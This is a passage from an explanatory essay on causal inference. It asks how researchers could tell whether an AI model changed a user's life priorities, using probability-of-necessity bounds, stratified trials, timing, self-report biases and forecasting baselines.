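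Tian and Pearl (2013), in *Probabilities of Causation*, give the general limits. If U is the share of users who change and N the share of non-users,

max(0, U − N) / U ≤ PN ≤ min(U, 1 − N) / U

Here the lower limit is 0.1 / 0.3, or one third, and the upper limit is 0.3 / 0.3, or one. These limits are provably the narrowest possible without adding assumptions.

The limits depend on exogeneity, which means that users and non-users would have changed at the same rates if they had swapped places. Random assignment achieves this on average. The probability is exactly one third only under a further assumption, monotonicity or "no prevention", which means that the assistant never prevents a change that would otherwise have happened. The nursery example is reason enough to doubt this assumption. The calculation also treats change as yes-or-no and assumes that one person's assistant doesn't affect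 anyone else.

A probability of one third would mean that, out of many changed users about whom we know nothing more, one in three would not have changed without the assistant. It would not mean that the assistant contributed a third of Petra's change. Courts have often held a defendant responsible for an illness if exposure more than doubled the risk, because the probability of necessity must then exceed one half. Tian and Pearl call this a conservative reading of "more probable than not". The assistant in the example raises the rate by half, so it would fail that test. But one third is a lower limit, and the true probability could be anything from there up to one, so failing the test doesn't show that the assistant probably didn't change Petra.

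### If Petra chose the assistant herself

Petra chose to use an assistant, and people who make that choice may already have been more likely to change. Researchers can correct for this by combining a trial, which assigns people to use an assistant or not, with a survey of people who chose for themselves.

Suppose 50 of 100 people choose to use an assistant, and 20 of them change, compared with 6 of the 50 non-users. The trial found that 20 of 100 people change when nobody has an assistant. The non-users account for 6 of those 20, so 14 of the users would have changed without the assistant. The assistant therefore caused the change in at least 6 of the 20 users who changed, so the probability that it changed a particular one of them is between 30% and 100%. Comparing the 40% of users who changed with the 12% of non-users would put the lower limit at 70%, which is too high because the users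 were more likely to change anyway.

This works only if the trial and the survey sampled the same kind of people. The combined data can also test the "no prevention" assumption. If only 15 of the 100 people in the survey had changed, compared with 20 with no assistant, the assistant must have prevented some changes. Passing this test doesn't prove the assumption, because the assistant could have prevented some changes while causing a larger number of others.

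### People more like Petra

Researchers can narrow the limits further by using what they measured about people before the trial, as Kuroki (2012) shows in *Stratified Analysis of "Probabilities of Causation"*. Suppose one participant in five was trying for a child at the start, as Petra was.

| Group | Users who change | Non-users who change | Limits on PN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trying for a child (20%) | 80% | 70% | 12.5% to 37.5% |
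| Everyone else (80%) | 17.5% | 7.5% | 57% to 100% |
| All participants | 30% | 20% | 33% to 100% |

The assistant raises the share of users who change by 10 percentage points in both groups. Among women like Petra, 70% would have changed without it and 80% change with it. Only 30 in 100 would have stayed as they were, so at most 30 of the 80 who changed did so because of the assistant. Petra would therefore more likely than not have changed anyway. Before the split into groups, the results of the same trial were consistent with any probability from one third up that the assistant caused her change. Combining the limits for the two groups also lowers the upper limit for all changed users from 100% to 67%.

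Researchers have to group people by characteristics they had at the start of the trial. If they grouped people by whether they had a baby during the trial, and the assistant had affected that decision, their estimate would leave out the influence it had through the baby.

They can't keep dividing until the group contains only people exactly like Petra, because the groups soon become too small to measure the effect reliably. Suppose the trial has 2,000 users and 2,000 non-users. About 400 in each arm would be trying for a child, and if one in ten of those was also planning to move city, 40 would be left in each arm. The standard error of the difference between two groups of 40 would be nearly 10 points, as large as the effect.

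Knowing how the assistant works can help when dividing people into smaller groups can't. Tian and Pearl's general limits assume nothing about which variables affect which, and *Bounding Probabilities of Causation with Partial Causal Diagrams* (2026) shows how to tighten them when researchers know part of the causal structure. For example, suppose they knew that an assistant could change this ranking only through conversations about home life. If Petra's logs contained no such conversations, the assistant could not have changed her ranking, whatever the group figures were. But she talked about the baby for months, so this knowledge would not rule the assistant out.

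### Changes that would have come later, and changes with two causes

Asking whether Petra would have changed anyway can mislead even when researchers know the answer, because the answer can depend on the survey date. Suppose she changed her ranking in month 15, and would have done so in month 24 without the assistant. The assistant was necessary for her change if researchers survey her in month 18, but not if they survey her in month 30. Similarly, in a group, 30% of users and 20% of non-users might have changed by month 18, and 50% of each by month 36. If the assistant never prevents a change, the probability of necessity falls from one third to zero between those two dates, although the assistant hasn't changed.

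When the assistant hastened a change, it is better to ask how much earlier the change came and what happened in between. If Petra turned down a promotion in month 16, those nine months may have altered the rest of her career, even though she would have come to agree with the decision in month 24. A study can detect this if it records when each person changes. The definition of influence in a DR-MDP also covers it, because it compares whole paths.

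In the other difficult case, two causes are each strong enough alone. Suppose the birth would have changed Petra's ranking without the assistant, and the assistant's encouragement would have changed it without the birth. She still changes if either one is removed, so neither seems to be the cause. Yet she did change, and she would still put career first if both had been missing. Lawyers meet the same problem when two fires merge and burn down a house that either would have destroyed.

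Petra would have changed even without the assistant, so the probability of necessity in this case understates how powerful the assistant was. The same assistant would have changed a woman without a child. The measure is more useful for the narrower question of whether to respect Petra's present ranking, because she would hold that ranking even if she had never used the assistant.

Timing can sometimes show which cause changed Petra's mind. If she had already changed it in month 10, three months before the birth, the birth can't have been the cause, although the pregnancy might have been. At most, the birth would have had the same effect later. A comparison that looks only at month 18 can't distinguish this from a case in which both causes acted at once, so the order of events has to come from Petra's own history.

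### Asking Petra

Petra may sincerely say that the assistant helped her to see what mattered, or that becoming a mother did, but the passers-by who denied that a stocking's position had affected their choice were just as sincere. In a 2005 experiment, Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues showed people pairs of photographs and asked which face they found more attractive. They sometimes secretly handed over the other picture before asking people to explain their choice. The participants noticed at most about a quarter of the swaps. Many explained why they had preferred the face they had rejected, and some mentioned details that only that face had. This effect is known as choice blindness.

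Preferences between two strangers' faces are weak, whereas Petra would certainly notice if someone told her she had never wanted a child. Explaining why her priorities changed is closer to the experiment, because she has no clear record to check her explanation against. An interviewer who asks Petra how the assistant changed her mind may also leave her believing that it did. Thomas Strandberg and colleagues (2018) gave people false feedback on their answers to political questions and found that their attitudes moved towards the false answers, in some cases for a week.

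Petra's own expectations are no better as a baseline. In a 2013 study of more than 19,000 people aged 18 to 68, Jordi Quoidbach, Daniel Gilbert and Timothy Wilson found that people of all ages reported having changed a good deal in the past ten years but expected to change little in the next ten. They called this the end-of-history illusion. If a researcher had asked Petra in January what she would want in eighteen months, she would probably have said that her career would still come first. Using that forecast as the baseline would attribute her whole change to the assistant, including any change the birth caused.

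Petra's account could in principle still change the probability. Suppose that the probability of necessity for women like her is 25%, and that she says the assistant changed her. If 60% of the women it changed would say this, and 20% of those who would have changed anyway would also say it, the probability for Petra rises to 50%. If the second figure is 40%, the probability rises only to 33%. Nobody knows either percentage for real users, and a trial can't measure them, because it doesn't show which of the changed users would have changed anyway.

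Facts that Petra can date are better evidence than her explanation. A message to her sister from the December before she installed the assistant, saying she was tired of putting work first, would show that the change had begun without it. Her partner or a close friend could also describe her priorities at different times. *Rank-Order Consistency and Profile Stability of Self- and Informant-Reports of Personal Values* found that other people's reports of someone's values were as stable over three years as the person's own. Stable reports can still be wrong, and a partner who hoped Petra would work less is not neutral. But he can help establish when she changed, which is easier to observe than why.

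### Two months without the assistant

Petra could stop using the assistant for two months and see whether her old ranking returns. If it did, the assistant might have been sustaining the new one, though going back to work after parental leave could also bring the old one back. If it didn't, she would learn little, because the birth may have changed her or the assistant may have had a lasting effect. People who had switched off X's algorithm, for example, kept seeing accounts they had found through it.

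Doctors sometimes test a drug on a single patient by switching between the drug and a placebo several times in random order. Petra could similarly use the assistant in some weeks and not in others, chosen at random. Suppose her weekly score for family over career has a standard deviation of 10 points for reasons unrelated to the assistant, and using the assistant adds 5 points. With ten weeks of each kind, the standard error of the difference would be 4.5 points, about as large as the effect. Reducing it to 2.5 points, half the size of the effect, would take 32 weeks of each. In that time, more than a year, her daughter would learn to walk and Petra would probably go back to work, and either could change her score. The method also works only for effects that fade within days, like the shift after a half-hour conversation with a chatbot. A lasting change in her values would carry over into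 the weeks without the assistant, so it would not show up in the comparison.

### A model of Petra from before

A researcher could also train a model on what Petra wrote and answered before January, use it to forecast her priorities eighteen months later, and treat the forecast as an estimate of what they would have been without the assistant. The training data would have to come from old emails, diaries or questionnaires, because her chat history begins on the day she started using the assistant.

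If a person's earlier score on a value correlates at 0.56 with her score one to two years later, a forecast based on the earlier score has a typical error of √(1 − 0.56²), or 0.83 standard deviations. Guessing the group average for everyone would have an error of 1. The effects of a half-hour conversation, at 0.37 to 0.51 standard deviations, would be well below the forecast's error even if they lasted. Several earlier measurements would reduce the noise, and a richer model might do better still, but records from before January would still leave out anything that happened to her later.

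The model also has no data on Petra as a mother, so its estimate of what a birth does has to come from other women. That makes it a more refined way of finding people like her, with the same limits on what a group can reveal about one person. If the researcher adds the move and the birth to the model's inputs, its forecast will be more accurate, but the baseline will include any part the assistant played in those events.

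The researcher can at least test the model on women who had children and never used an assistant, then compare its error for Petra with its errors for them. If Petra has moved further from her forecast than 95 in 100 of those women, that would be a reason to look more closely at her conversations. But 5 in 100 of them moved as far as she did without using an assistant. Among 100,000 new mothers who use assistants, about 5,000 would therefore look as unusual as Petra even if the assistants had no effect on anyone.
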